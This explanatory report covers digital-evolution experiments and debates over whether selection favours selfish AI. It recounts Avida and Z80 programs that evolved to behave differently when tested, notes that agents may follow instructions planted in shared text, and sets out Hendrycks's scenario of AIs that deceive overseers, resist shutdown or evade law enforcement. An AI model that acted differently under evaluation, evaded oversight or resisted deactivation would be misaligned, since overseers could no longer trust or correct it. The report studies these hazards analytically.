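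Fitness in this set-up is the combined reward for logic functions multiplied by copying efficiency, which is the length of the genome divided by the number of instructions the organism executes to make a copy. The ancestor executed 189 instructions to copy its 50-instruction genome, an efficiency of about 0.26. The reward is imposed, since the researchers decided which functions count and how much each is worth. Copying efficiency is emergent, because nobody scores an organism for copying itself in fewer steps or for having daughters that survive their mutations. An organism that halved its copying steps would double its fitness, which is no more than it would gain from performing NOT. With the full table of rewards in force, the imposed part is therefore much larger than the emergent part, and evolution in Avida is closer to breeding than evolution in Tierra was.

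The reward does not determine how a program earns it. In Avida's early days, Adami rewarded organisms for adding numbers, and within six months they did so reliably. He could follow some of their methods, but he told *Discover* that others seemed "completely insane" (Zimmer 2005).

### Survival of the flattest

The fastest copier does not always take over. *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) reviews an experiment that Claus Wilke, Adami and three colleagues published in 2001. The team evolved each of 40 strains of digital organisms for 1,000 generations in two separate populations, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. The strains from the low-mutation populations tended to copy themselves faster. The team then picked the 12 pairs with the largest differences in speed. In each pair the faster strain was at least 1.5 times as fast as its partner, and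 in two pairs it was more than ten times as fast.

The researchers then made the two strains of each pair compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster strain won all 12 contests at low rates, but lost all 12 and died out at high rates.

A copy adds to a strain's numbers only if it works. Suppose one in ten mutations is harmless in strain A, one in five is harmless in strain B, and the rest are fatal. If half of all copies carry a mutation, 100 copies of A yield 55 working programs and 100 copies of B yield 60. If nearly every copy carries one, A yields about 10 and B about 20, so A would have to copy itself about twice as fast to keep up.

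Wilke and Adami give a strain's growth rate as σQ, where σ is its copying speed and Q is the fraction of its copies that work. They assume that Q = e^(−αμ), where μ is the mutation rate and α measures how easily mutations ruin a program. In their example, strain A copies 10% faster than strain B (σ of 1.1 against 1) but is twice as fragile (α of 0.4 against 0.2). At a mutation rate of 0.1, A grows at 1.06 and B at 0.98. At a rate of 1, A grows at 0.74 and B at 0.82. They grow equally fast at a mutation rate of about 0.48. Above that rate, in terms of the Price equation, selection still favours copying speed, but the faster strain loses more in transmission than it gains from selection.

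The name "survival of the flattest" comes from imagining a map of all possible programs, with height representing copying speed. The fast strain is on a high, narrow peak, where almost any mutation greatly slows copying, while the slow strain is on a lower, flatter hill, where most mutations change little.

The experiment suggests that ranking variants one by one is an unreliable way to foresee a population-level hazard. Wilke and Adami note that no measurement of an individual organism is enough to predict the winner, because the outcome depends on the average fitness of a program and its mutants. Corrupting the copies of a fast-spreading program would therefore be a doubtful way to suppress it, since this could favour a slower relative that is harder to disrupt.

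Both inferences depend on high mutation rates, which the experimenters chose. In one pair of strains, the slow one began to win at about 1.25 mutations per copy, more than five times the rate that Lenski and colleagues used. Ordinary file copying makes almost no errors, and the fast strain wins when errors are that rare. Some RNA viruses mutate about once per genome, but Wilke and Adami acknowledged in 2003 that virologists had no clear evidence of the effect. Researchers confirmed the effect in subviral pathogens in 2006, and *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* mentions further work with viruses that infect bacteria.

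Selection for robustness also occurs under quite different rules in genetic programming, where researchers breed programs according to a score they impose. These programs often accumulate junk code. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, explain that junk absorbs mutations that would otherwise hit working code, so programs with more of it have more undamaged offspring. Researchers do not reward the junk, and it slows the programs down. It also slows further adaptation, because fewer mutations change what a program does. Selection for robustness can therefore make a population less able to acquire new abilities, including harmful ones.

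### How a complex function evolves

In a 2003 experiment, Lenski and colleagues investigated how a population could evolve EQU, a function that the ancestor could not perform and no single mutation could produce. The shortest program they could write for it took 19 instructions. They started 50 populations of 3,600 ancestors each, rewarded all nine functions, and ran them for nearly 16,000 ancestral generations. EQU evolved in 23 of the 50.

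In a second set of 50 populations, the team rewarded only EQU, and it evolved in none. These populations produced more variants than the first set, about 21 million each on average against 12 million, but selection did not favor the simpler functions from which EQU had evolved in other populations. The team also tested the 36 environments made by withholding the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions, with ten populations in each. EQU evolved at least once in every environment and in 124 of the 360 populations overall (34%). The rate with all the rewards was 46%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

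Because Avida records every ancestor, Lenski and colleagues could follow one lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step, counting only steps where a daughter differed from its parent. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Two of the harmful steps cut fitness by more than half, and one of those came immediately before EQU. That mutation destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, but when the researchers reversed it in the first organism that performed EQU, the organism could no longer perform EQU. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended in this way on a harmful mutation one step earlier.

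Only one or two mutations separated the first organism that performed EQU from a parent that could not, although the function relied on between 17 and 43 instructions, most of which had accumulated for other reasons. If EQU had been dangerous, testing the parent for EQU would have given no warning. Testing for its components would have worked better, because the parents already performed between four and eight of the simpler functions. The partial-reward environments also suggest that removing one or two intermediate steps is a weak safeguard if the ability can evolve by several routes.

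The experiment does not support the idea that selection will build a complex ability that brings no advantage. EQU carried the largest reward, and 20 of the 23 mutations that produced it would have been harmful without that reward, mostly because they damaged other functions. Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck" by rewarding the intermediate steps, and answer that Darwin's theory requires useful intermediates. That is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of Darwin's theory, but it does not show how often the components of a harmful ability are useful by themselves.

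### Hosts, parasites and complexity without a rising reward

Standard Avida lacked the interactions that had made Tierra lively. Adami wrote that it had virtually no coevolution, in which two kinds of organism each evolve in response to the other. *Digital Evolution*, a 2003 magazine feature, reports a similar criticism from the evolutionary ecologist Paul Rainey, who thought the field still lacked an ecological dimension.

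*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments in a version of Avida with parasites. Hosts had to perform at least one of the nine logic functions to obtain the resource they needed for copying, but difficult functions brought no more of it than easy ones. A parasite could infect a host if the two had a function in common, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time. Researchers wrote parasitism into Avida's rules, whereas in Tierra a flipped bit had turned a free-living program into a parasite. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains that free-living organisms in Avida cannot evolve into parasites, nor parasites into free-living organisms.

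The team ran 50 host populations with parasites and 50 without, all starting from organisms that performed only NOT. EQU evolved in 17 of the populations with parasites and in none of the others. The runs were longer and the populations larger than in the 2003 study, so each study's results are best compared with its own controls.

| Study | Reward for logic functions | Parasites | Populations that evolved EQU |
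|---|---|---|---|
| Lenski and colleagues | Rises with difficulty, all nine rewarded | No | 23 of 50 |
| Lenski and colleagues | Rises with difficulty, one or two simpler functions unrewarded | No | 124 of 360 |
| Lenski and colleagues | EQU only | No | 0 of 50 |
| Zaman and colleagues | Equal for all functions | No | 0 of 50 |
| Zaman and colleagues | Equal for all functions | Yes | 17 of 50 |

Zaman and colleagues trace this effect to the range of parasites in each population. A simple arms race does not explain it, because a difficult function gave no protection against a parasite that could perform it. Most hosts performed a single function, while parasites came to perform four or five, including functions that hosts had since abandoned. A host lineage that went back to an old function therefore met parasites that could still infect it. It could escape only through a function that few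 parasites performed, and once the easy functions had run out, only harder ones were left. The researchers call this a "memory" of earlier hosts, which consisted of the parasites still present in the population.

They checked this explanation by interfering with the parasites:

- In one version they kept a single resistant host and a single infective parasite at each round, which removed the variety. Hosts became no more complex than those that had never met parasites.
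- When they froze the mix of parasites as it stood halfway through an earlier run, hosts became more complex than without parasites, but less so than with parasites that could respond to them.
- Replaying the changes in the parasites from an earlier run, with no response to the current hosts, also gave an intermediate result.
- When they removed all parasites halfway through, the hosts lost much of their complexity but not all of it.

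Mutations that swapped one function for another in a single step were more than ten times as common in hosts that had coevolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved alone. Lineages in which such mutations were common had escaped parasites more often, so more of them survived, even though selection could not favour a future escape directly.

The controlled runs also support Ray's single comparison in Tierra, where a parasite helped more kinds of host survive. In Avida, the last common ancestor of all surviving hosts typically lived 70% of the way through a run without parasites but only 3% of the way through one with them, so parasites kept old host lineages from replacing one another.

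The main result for hazards is that abilities can grow more complex without anyone rewarding complexity, as long as other programs keep exploiting the simpler ones. It seems reasonable to extend this to a filter that blocks programs for what they do, since it would also favour variants that can change their behaviour in one step. The extension depends on two of Avida's rules. A host needed only one function, and all functions earned the same reward, so a host would lose little by giving up a targeted function. Escape would be harder if the targeted behaviour were the only one rewarded. Because the researchers supplied the parasites and fixed their share at 80%, the experiment doesn't show how likely exploitation is to arise.

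### Asexual and recombining populations

The organisms in all these experiments each had one parent. Dusan Misevic, working with Ofria and Lenski, added a form of recombination to Avida. *Digital Sex* (Misevic, 2006) reports three sets of experiments with it. When an organism divides this way, its daughter goes to a "birth chamber" and waits for a second daughter. The two exchange one continuous stretch of code from corresponding places in their genomes, and both then go to random cells.

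The first set of experiments tested whether recombination helps small populations survive. A small population can lose its best programs through drift, and harmful mutations then pile up. Recombination can reverse this, because two programs with different faults can have a daughter with neither. Misevic compared 100 asexual and 100 recombining populations at each of 30 combinations of population size and mutation rate. Survival differed in 13 combinations, always in favour of recombination, but the difference was statistically significant in only four. The gap was largest with 32 organisms and ten mutations per genome, where 18 asexual and 70 recombining populations survived. However, at a mutation rate of 0.3, the surviving asexual populations had the higher average fitness at population sizes of 16 and 64.

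In the second set, 100 asexual and 100 recombining populations evolved for more than 10,000 generations in the same environment, with rewards for all nine functions. Misevic then disabled the instructions of sampled organisms one at a time to find which function each one served. In recombining populations, the instructions for a function were closer together and overlapped less with those for other functions. On a scale from 0 to 1, compactness averaged 0.82 in recombining populations and 0.70 in asexual ones, and separateness averaged 0.84 and 0.77. Recombining organisms were also more robust to mutation, typically keeping about 28% of their fitness after a single random mutation, compared with 17% for asexual organisms.

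A quirk of Avida complicated the comparison. The ancestor's copying loop checks once per pass whether copying is finished. If a mutation adds a second copying instruction to the loop and the genome has an odd length, the check can miss the end, and the program copies itself twice into one daughter. Average genome length had at least doubled in 35 recombining populations but only nine asexual ones. When Misevic left these populations out, the recombining populations no longer had a significant fitness advantage, but their code was still more compact and less overlapping. The evidence that recombination affected code structure is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made the organisms fitter.

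In the third set of experiments, mutations could switch an organism between asexual reproduction and recombination. The environment had 68 changeable substrates, each with a matching function. At any time, performing the matching function sped an organism up for 25 substrates and slowed it down for the other 43, and substrates kept moving between the two groups. Across 960 populations, recombination did best where the groups changed quickly and the gains from a good substrate outweighed the losses from a bad one. In the setting most favourable to recombination, more than 65% of populations were mainly recombining at the end. Where the losses equalled or exceeded the gains, asexual reproduction dominated at every speed of change.

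If recombination sorts code into compact blocks, all the code for a harmful trait could pass from one lineage to another without the rest of the original program. Misevic did not test this, though he suggests that such modular genomes may adapt more easily. The results also reflect a design that favored sexual reproduction. Partners met at random with almost no penalty, and both daughters survived the exchange, whereas in many living species sex halves the rate at which a population can grow. Merging AI models, which is part of the 2026 dispute over evolvable AI, combines programs under yet another set of rules.

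### The organisms that stopped copying during a test

In the experiments described so far, researchers added rewards and did not control copying speed. Ofria once tried to keep it from increasing. He was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates and wanted to separate the advantage of robustness to harmful mutations from the advantage of the extra speed that comes from logic functions. If no organism could copy itself faster than its parent, he could study robustness more directly. Lehman and colleagues recount the experiment in their collection of first-hand stories from researchers in the field.

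Ofria set up the following procedure:

1. Whenever a mutation occurred, the software paused the run.
2. It placed the mutant alone in a separate test environment and measured how fast it copied itself.
3. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the software deleted it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population.

Copying speeds stayed constant at first, as Ofria expected, but then began to rise. He eventually found that he had been supplying the same input numbers in every test. The organisms had evolved not to copy themselves when they received those numbers, so they scored zero in the test and passed as harmless. In the main population, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

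Organisms in Avida read input numbers to perform logic functions, and a mutation can make a program's next step depend on the numbers it has read. The test deleted fast-copying mutants that also copied quickly on the test's numbers, but it spared any whose copying happened to fail on them. The spared mutants left more descendants than their slower neighbours, and the same test screened those descendants' mutations in turn. Over many generations, selection filled the population with programs that copied themselves quickly on ordinary inputs and stopped on the test's inputs, though no organism needed to know about the test.

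The programs represented the input numbers, which they held in their registers, but they had no representation of a test, of Ofria or of the deleted mutants, and no aim of deceiving anyone. Lehman and colleagues compare the behaviour to playing dead before a predator. The comparison describes the effect well, but the behaviour was advantageous only because of the deletions, which happened outside the organisms.

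Ofria first changed the test by drawing its inputs at random from the same distribution as those in the main environment, so that organisms could not recognize the test by its inputs. This helped, but speeds kept rising. Organisms now performed the speed-raising functions only some of the time, which a program can do by acting on some random inputs and not on others. A program that performed a function half the time had a 50% chance of appearing slow during its test.

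A small calculation shows why that was enough. Suppose a function doubles copying speed and a mutant performs it in half of its lifetimes. Its average speed is then 1.5 times that of its neighbours, the same advantage that the takers had. The test would kill half of such mutants, halving the number of lineages that got started. But only new mutations triggered a test, so a survivor's exact copies faced none, and their ratio to the other organisms could grow by half in every generation.

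The repair that finally worked measured organisms in the running population instead of in a separate test. Ofria tracked copying speeds along each lineage and deleted any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. An organism could no longer pass by copying slowly only during the test, because the software now measured the same behaviour that determined how many copies it left.

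This is the Avida result most relevant to hazards that no program intends. Ofria imposed a criterion that conflicted with emergent fitness, and as long as behavior in the test could differ from behavior in the population, selection favored variants that met the criterion in the test and violated it in the population. His control over which mutants survived helped cause this, because without the deletions, stopping during the test would have given no advantage. The result is therefore a reason not to assume that a breeder scenario is safe merely because humans decide which variants to keep.

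The Avida story is still an anecdote, because Lehman and colleagues don't give the number of runs, the evolved code or how long the change took. They also chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection cannot show how often such things happen. But other stories in it, from systems unlike Avida, follow the same pattern. GenProg, a program-repair system, scored candidate programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. A candidate that deleted the files received a perfect score, and so did every other candidate in its population.

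Ofria's case was possible because Avida's rules let organisms read inputs, gave them room for code that reacted to those inputs, and exposed them to the test often enough for selection to act on how they behaved in it. The final repair depended on Avida just as much, because Ofria could measure every organism where it lived, compare it with its recorded ancestors and delete it immediately.

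## Self-copying programs that arise without a designed ancestor

Tierra and almost all Avida experiments started from a hand-written program that could already copy itself. Since the 1990s, several groups have instead filled the memory with random code to find out whether copying can begin without such a program.

### Amoeba

Andrew Pargellis, a scientist at Bell Laboratories, modelled his Amoeba system on Tierra but gave it no designed ancestor. Andrew Braunberg described Amoeba in *SIGNAL Magazine* in April 1996, and Harper (1996) reposted the article to a mailing list under the heading *Re: Modelling of abiogenesis*. Each run began with 40 random programs, each made of one to 25 instructions from a set of 16. If none of them could copy itself, the software added another 40. About one random program in 10,000 could copy itself, or about one in every 250 batches. Pargellis ran the experiment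 more than 100 times.

Pargellis chose the instructions and limited program length to make copiers as common as possible, and five instructions were enough for a program to copy itself unaided. Evolution then went much as it had in Tierra. Programs lost useless code and gained extra copying instructions. "Viruses" of two or three instructions used their neighbours' resources, which shows that parasites can evolve without a hand-written ancestor.

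A later version had 32 instructions, chosen so that a random program would need nine essential ones to copy itself. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) reports that colonies arose whose members had only seven. Neighbours in a colony shared instruction pointers, so no member needed code to keep its own pointer. If the essential instructions must be consecutive, needing two fewer makes such a program about a thousand times (32²) more likely to arise by chance.

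*Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World* (Greenbaum and Pargellis, 2017) describes what happens in Amoeba before the first self-copying program appears. Some instructions become more common than others, short fragments of code spread through memory, and fragments then combine into programs that copy themselves. Unlike Tierra, Amoeba has no write protection.

### Chance copiers in Avida

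Random search can find self-copying programs in Avida, although its designers wrote an ancestor because they assumed it couldn't. A thousand processors, each testing a million sequences a second, would need about 50,000 years to find one particular sequence of 15 instructions, but many different sequences can copy themselves. LaBar and colleagues found 170 among three billion random genomes, counting only those whose daughters could also reproduce. C G, LaBar and colleagues then tested every possible genome of seven and eight instructions (*Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, 2017).

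| Genome length | Genomes tested | Copiers found |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | All 8 billion | 0 |
| 8 | 1 billion at random | 6 |
| 8 | All 209 billion | 914 |
| 15 | 1 billion at random | 58 |
| 30 | 1 billion at random | 106 |

Nearly all of the 170 could evolve to copy faster, and all 58 copiers of length 15 evolved at least one logic function in at least one of ten runs. The hand-written ancestor of the same length did so in only one run of ten and was the least evolvable of the group by this measure. Evolution in Avida therefore does not seem to depend on a special quality that its designers put into the ancestor.

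The first self-copying program need not copy itself accurately. In *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2016) searched a billion genomes of length 15 and found 75 that copied themselves. Only 22 of them made exact copies when mutation was off. The other 53 always produced altered offspring, but their descendants eventually included exact copiers.

To copy itself, a program has to place its writing position 15 instructions ahead of its reading position. Of the 75 programs, 62 did this with a single jump, 12 first ran through their copying loop about 15 times, and one mixed the two methods. If the loop has L instructions, V of which copy, the fittest programs in the first class need 15 − L + 15L/V steps per copy, and the second class needs 15L more. With L = 5 and V = 3, the first class needs 35 steps and the second needs 110.

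The first class evolved to copy faster, but the second was better at acquiring new abilities. Seven of the second class's 12 members evolved a logic function in every run, while 36 of the 62 in the first class never did. Mutations that sped up copying had used up the space where a new function could have arisen. After the team evolved the first class for speed alone, only seven of its members could still acquire a function, down from 26.

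C G and colleagues found no such trade-off at length eight, where genomes could grow. The class that loops first was fitter, grew longer genomes and was the only one to evolve logic functions. No single mutation led from one class to the other. Knowing only that a program copies itself is therefore a poor guide to what its descendants might do, because their prospects depended on how it copied and whether its genome could grow.

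The team also put all 914 copiers into one population and repeated this 200 times. In 131 of those runs, the most common program at the end descended from one of the same three copiers. If copiers are rare, the later population depends heavily on which one happens to arise first, but if many arise together, the fittest usually take over.

### "Computational Life": copying from paired random programs

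Amoeba and Avida both supply special instructions for reproduction, such as one that reserves memory for a daughter program. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) uses no such instructions. It extends Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language, so that a program's code and data share the same string of bytes. The extended language, BFF, has ten instructions. Four move two "heads" left or right along the string, two add or subtract one from a byte, two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and two mark the start and end of a loop. The other 246 byte values do nothing when run.

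The main experiment worked as follows:

1. The software filled 131,072 programs, each 64 bytes long, with random bytes.
2. In every round, or epoch, it paired programs at random and joined each pair into one string of 128 bytes.
3. It ran the string from its first byte until the program ended or had read 8,192 characters. The code could change any byte in the string, including its own instructions.
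4. It cut the string in half and put both halves back.
5. It also changed bytes at random, at a rate of 0.024%.

This procedure does not score or copy programs, so a program can spread only if its own code copies it over a partner.

One copier from these runs copies itself over its partner with a short loop. Both heads start at the first byte. The loop moves the writing head one place left, which on the first pass wraps it around to the far end of the partner. It then copies the byte under the reading head to that place and moves the reading head one place right. Repeating this writes the program backwards over the partner. The copier's code happens to be a palindrome, so the reversed version works too. In half of its pairings, though, the partner comes first and runs first, and may destroy the copier.

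To detect a takeover, the researchers compressed the whole population, which shrinks sharply once it consists mostly of copies. Copiers took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within about 16,000 epochs. Three comparisons tested where they came from:

- Without random mutation, copiers took over about as often. When the researchers also fixed the pattern of pairings in advance, the share was roughly 50%.
- Runs that stopped after 128 epochs ended in a takeover only three times in 1,000, so few copiers can have been present at the start.
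- With one hand-written copier added, 22% of such short runs ended in a takeover. Most single copiers therefore failed to spread in that time.

How often self-copying programs took over depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte could copy itself, copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, no takeover occurred in billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, and a variant of the language with a 25-byte copier had no takeovers either. Hand-written copiers spread quickly in both SUBLEQ versions, so the obstacle was getting a first copier to appear.

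### What random mutation can do by itself

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another. In July 2026, Knierim, Versari and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier paper, revised that conclusion in *BFF*. They had developed a test for individual copiers. It runs a program and its successive copies with random partners, so it can find copiers that die out before they spread. Using a variant of BFF, they counted how many programs they had to test before finding the first copier.

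| How new programs arise | Average number tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Pairs of programs run together | 5 million |
| New random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| New random programs, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |
| Mutation of 1 byte in 100, all values equally likely | 440 million |
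| Mutation of 1 byte in 200, half instructions or the value 64 | 1.9 million |

The value 64 helps because it can place the two heads exactly one program apart, so that a copy lands in the right position.

Random change can find copiers faster than interaction does, but only when the researchers choose the mix of bytes well. With all values equally likely, mutating one byte in 100 took nearly 90 times as many programs to find a copier as pairing did. Interaction alone was still enough to produce copiers in the earlier runs without mutation, but it no longer appears to be an unusually powerful way for BFF programs to search for them.

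Copiers still need to interact with other programs to spread, so one that arises in an isolated program stays a single program. Knierim and colleagues also cancelled interactions that joined pieces of code in more than a set number of steps. Copiers still appeared but did not take over. Spread matters more than first appearance for a population-level hazard, because one copier that never interacts with another program changes almost nothing.

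### Copying and calculation in 32 bytes

The BFF copiers did nothing except copy. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) asked whether copying and a useful ability could arise together. They ran machine code for the Z80, a real microprocessor, on an emulator. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had already seen copiers arise among random 16-byte Z80 programs.

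The new study divided 524,288 random 32-byte programs among 32 grids, or "niches". Each niche had its own polynomial to compute, such as 2n or n² + n, and the Z80 has no multiplication instruction. Before a program could interact with a partner, the software tested it on three inputs between 0 and 15. A program that failed had a 30% chance of interacting, while one that passed had a chance of 1 − Ck/512, where k is its average number of steps and C, normally 0.3, sets the penalty per step. The partner was usually a neighbour, but 5% of the time it came from anywhere in the population.

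Passing the test gave a program more chances to interact, but the program still had to copy itself with its own code. Fitness was therefore partly imposed by the test and partly emergent.

Copying and calculation evolved in the same programs. Across 2,000 runs of a million epochs each, populations solved the 18 linear tasks in the large majority of runs, the ten quadratic tasks in about 50% to 60% on average, and each of the four cubic tasks in 3.8% to 7.0%. A task counted as solved when at least a tenth of the programs in its niche gave the right answer for all 16 inputs.

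**The tasks changed how programs copied themselves.** The first copiers filled all 32 bytes with pairs of load and push instructions, and the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Copiers built on LDIR, an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, then replaced them. LDIR copiers need only a few bytes, which leaves room for arithmetic, and they survive mutation better. They also took over without tasks, but more slowly. When the researchers disabled LDIR and two related instructions, populations with tasks still evolved compact copiers, though later, by looping a fourth instruction, LDD. Without tasks, that change was incomplete even after ten million epochs.

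**A penalty for running time made some programs behave differently under test.** Across 800 runs with eight values of the penalty C, programs took fewer steps as the penalty rose (correlation −0.61), mostly by halting once they had the answer. A minority halted only during the test, and this became more common as the penalty rose (correlation 0.21). These programs relied on a register that always held zero when two programs met but held the input during the test, and 15 of the 16 inputs were nonzero.

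Some lineages used the same register to skip copying during the test, when the software discards any copy. One program that doubled its input spent 46 of its 55 steps on this copy. Skipping it would have raised the program's chance of interacting from 96.8% to 99.5%. In two of the programs that did skip it, the same two bytes act as the copying instruction or as part of a memory address, depending on where the processor starts reading. An examiner who tested such a program only on inputs from 1 to 15 would never see it copy itself.

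This resembles what Ofria's organisms did in his test environment, but Cicala and colleagues applied weaker pressure because they only penalized steps, whereas Ofria deleted fast copiers.

**Solutions to easier tasks helped programs solve harder ones.** Programs in fully separate niches solved only linear tasks. Populations that devoted all 524,288 programs to a single task solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, and partial credit for near misses did not help. When programs were occasionally paired with partners from another niche, code that solved one polynomial could become the starting point for solving another. Isolation limited what evolved, although copiers could still arise in each niche.

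Populations that had to evolve their own means of copying also solved tasks less often. In a control where the software made exact copies, populations solved the quadratic tasks in more than 96% of runs on average, and each cubic task in 21.0% to 30.8%. Someone who wanted capable programs would do better to supply the copying, as breeders do, than to wait for it to evolve.

### Which real computers would allow this

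These experiments show that a rule against writing self-copying programs would not be enough to prevent them wherever programs can overwrite one another and the machine runs the result. In BFF and the Z80 experiments, a program writes directly over another program's code. In Avida, the software removes another program to make room for a new copy. In all of them, the machine runs the new code without anyone having to approve it.

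The experimental machines also tolerate faulty programs. In the Z80 experiments, every memory address is valid because addresses wrap around, and the emulator resets the processor before each run. A random program can hardly crash anything, and it can run again in a later round. Ray had guessed that real machine code might be too brittle to support much evolution. The Z80 results are evidence against that guess as it applies to the instructions themselves, but not as it applies to a whole computer.

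A self-copying program is unlikely to arise by chance on an ordinary laptop or phone. The operating system gives each running program its own memory, and the processor normally blocks the execution of memory marked as data. Phones usually also check that an approved developer has signed an app. Software flaws can defeat these protections, but random code is unlikely to exploit them. To copy itself on such a machine, a program must find its own file, write a new one and start the copy. If that required even 20 bytes with exact values, only about one random 20-byte string in 10⁴⁸ would have them.

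Some systems are more open. Early home computers built around chips like the Z80 had no memory protection, and many cheap embedded devices still have none, but they usually run a few programs that their makers or owners chose. Websites that display visitors' text without removing scripts let one visitor's code run in another's browser. A script that Samy Kamkar wrote in 2005 copied itself across MySpace profiles this way. Software registries are also open, because build servers download and run strangers' packages, and a malicious package that steals a maintainer's credentials can alter other packages. In these systems, self-copying would realistically start with code that a person wrote, which selection could then modify if the copies varied.

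AI agents that read and write shared text come closer to the experimental conditions than most conventional software does. An agent may treat a sentence in a web page, an email or a shared note as an instruction, whoever wrote it, and may be able to write to the same places. Text also tolerates changes that would break machine code; the prompts in the arithmetic market still worked after they were rewritten. Copying would not have to begin from random bytes, since a language model with access to files and a command line can already use ordinary copying tools. How open such a system is to self-copying depends on its permissions, above all on whether an agent can write text that other agents will act on without a person's approval.

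## Whether competition selects for selfish AI: the argument from 2023 and its critics

People already copy AI systems in great numbers, so selection among these systems does not require programs that copy themselves. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection will favour AI agents that act against human interests, even if no developer wants such agents. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that people breed AI much as they breed dogs, and that breeding need not produce selfish animals.

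### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI development meets Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and differential reproduction.
2. Competition among companies and armed forces strengthens selection and weakens the safety measures that might counter it.
3. Selection tends to produce selfish traits.
4. The most influential AIs will therefore tend to have selfish traits.

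In 2023, Hendrycks wrote that natural selection "may be a dominant force" in AI development, but acknowledged that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this. Hendrycks (2024) made a stronger claim in a set of slides: "Some amount of misalignment is inevitable given natural selection."

In one example from the 2023 paper, companies give their agents goals together with constraints such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. That agent has every option a stricter agent has, plus some extra ones, so it sometimes earns more. Its owner expands, competitors copy the design, and the looser constraint spreads.

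The example depends on weak enforcement. If a breach earns $100,000 but carries a one-in-ten chance of a $2 million fine, the company loses $100,000 on average, and the stricter agent does better.

### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it helps an agent's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent's feelings or motives. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, behaves selfishly without ill will when it makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant. Similarly, an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless often behaves selfishly without intending to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on the paper, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By that definition, an AI behaves selfishly if it helps people build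 more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret.

Such a broad definition makes the premise about selfishness easier to support but the conclusion less alarming. Under it, spreadsheet software that replaced bookkeepers would count as selfish. Yet Hendrycks also predicts AIs with "no motivation to cooperate with humans" that deceive their overseers and resist deactivation. Evidence that useful programs displace workers does not support those predictions, and deception, self-preservation and power-seeking each need separate evidence.

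Boudry and Friederich see a similar ambiguity in talk of selfish genes. They think it is misleading, though not strictly wrong, to say that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate breeders into copying them by producing floppy ears and fluffy fur, because this gives no reason to expect the spaniel to be domineering.

### Whether AI development meets Lewontin's conditions

Three claims support the first premise. Companies, armies and individuals want different things from AI, so their systems differ. New systems resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and designs. Users also adopt some systems more than others. Hendrycks compares this with the history of web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users as the web changed, and Microsoft replaced it with a browser based on the same technology as its rival Chrome.

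Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet these conditions but think this establishes little, because populations can meet them to different degrees. They use Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian spaces" framework, which places populations along several dimensions, such as how faithful copying is and how much an individual's success depends on its own features. In the clearest cases of natural selection, variation is mostly small and undirected, and offspring inherit from few parents. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas across lineages, redesign whole systems at once and can partly predict what a change will do.

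The worked example shows how much difference deliberate redesign can make. Suppose that when takers are 10% of the population, developers start to find and remove the harmful behaviour in some of the takers' copies.

| Share of takers' copies corrected in each generation | What happens to the takers |
|---|---|
| None | They take over |
| 20% | They level off at 40% of the population |
| 30% | They stay at 10% |
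| One third or more | They die out |

The Price equation splits the change in a trait's average value into a part due to selection and a part due to changes during transmission. Correcting a harmful trait makes the transmission part negative, and enough correction outweighs the part due to selection. So although AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, whether a harmful trait spreads also depends on how often developers detect and remove it.

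Selection also takes generations. With the takers' advantage and no correction, a variant that starts as one program in a million needs about 34 generations to reach half the population. Hendrycks expects AI generations to become so short that millions or billions could pass in a human lifetime. The length of a generation depends on what people copy. A company may take months to replace a major model, but users can rewrite an agent's prompt and pass it on many times in a day.

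The premise would fail if differences between AI systems had no effect on which ones people adopted, or if one system displaced all the others. Hendrycks imagines something close to the second case in a deliberately optimistic story, where a single careful laboratory supplies most or all advanced AI. Today, by contrast, many companies sell competing models.

### Blind selection and domestication

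Boudry and Friederich object most strongly to the step from selection to selfishness. They call selection blind when no agent with foresight decides which variants reproduce. Under domestication, people control reproduction, as in the breeder scenario. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates.

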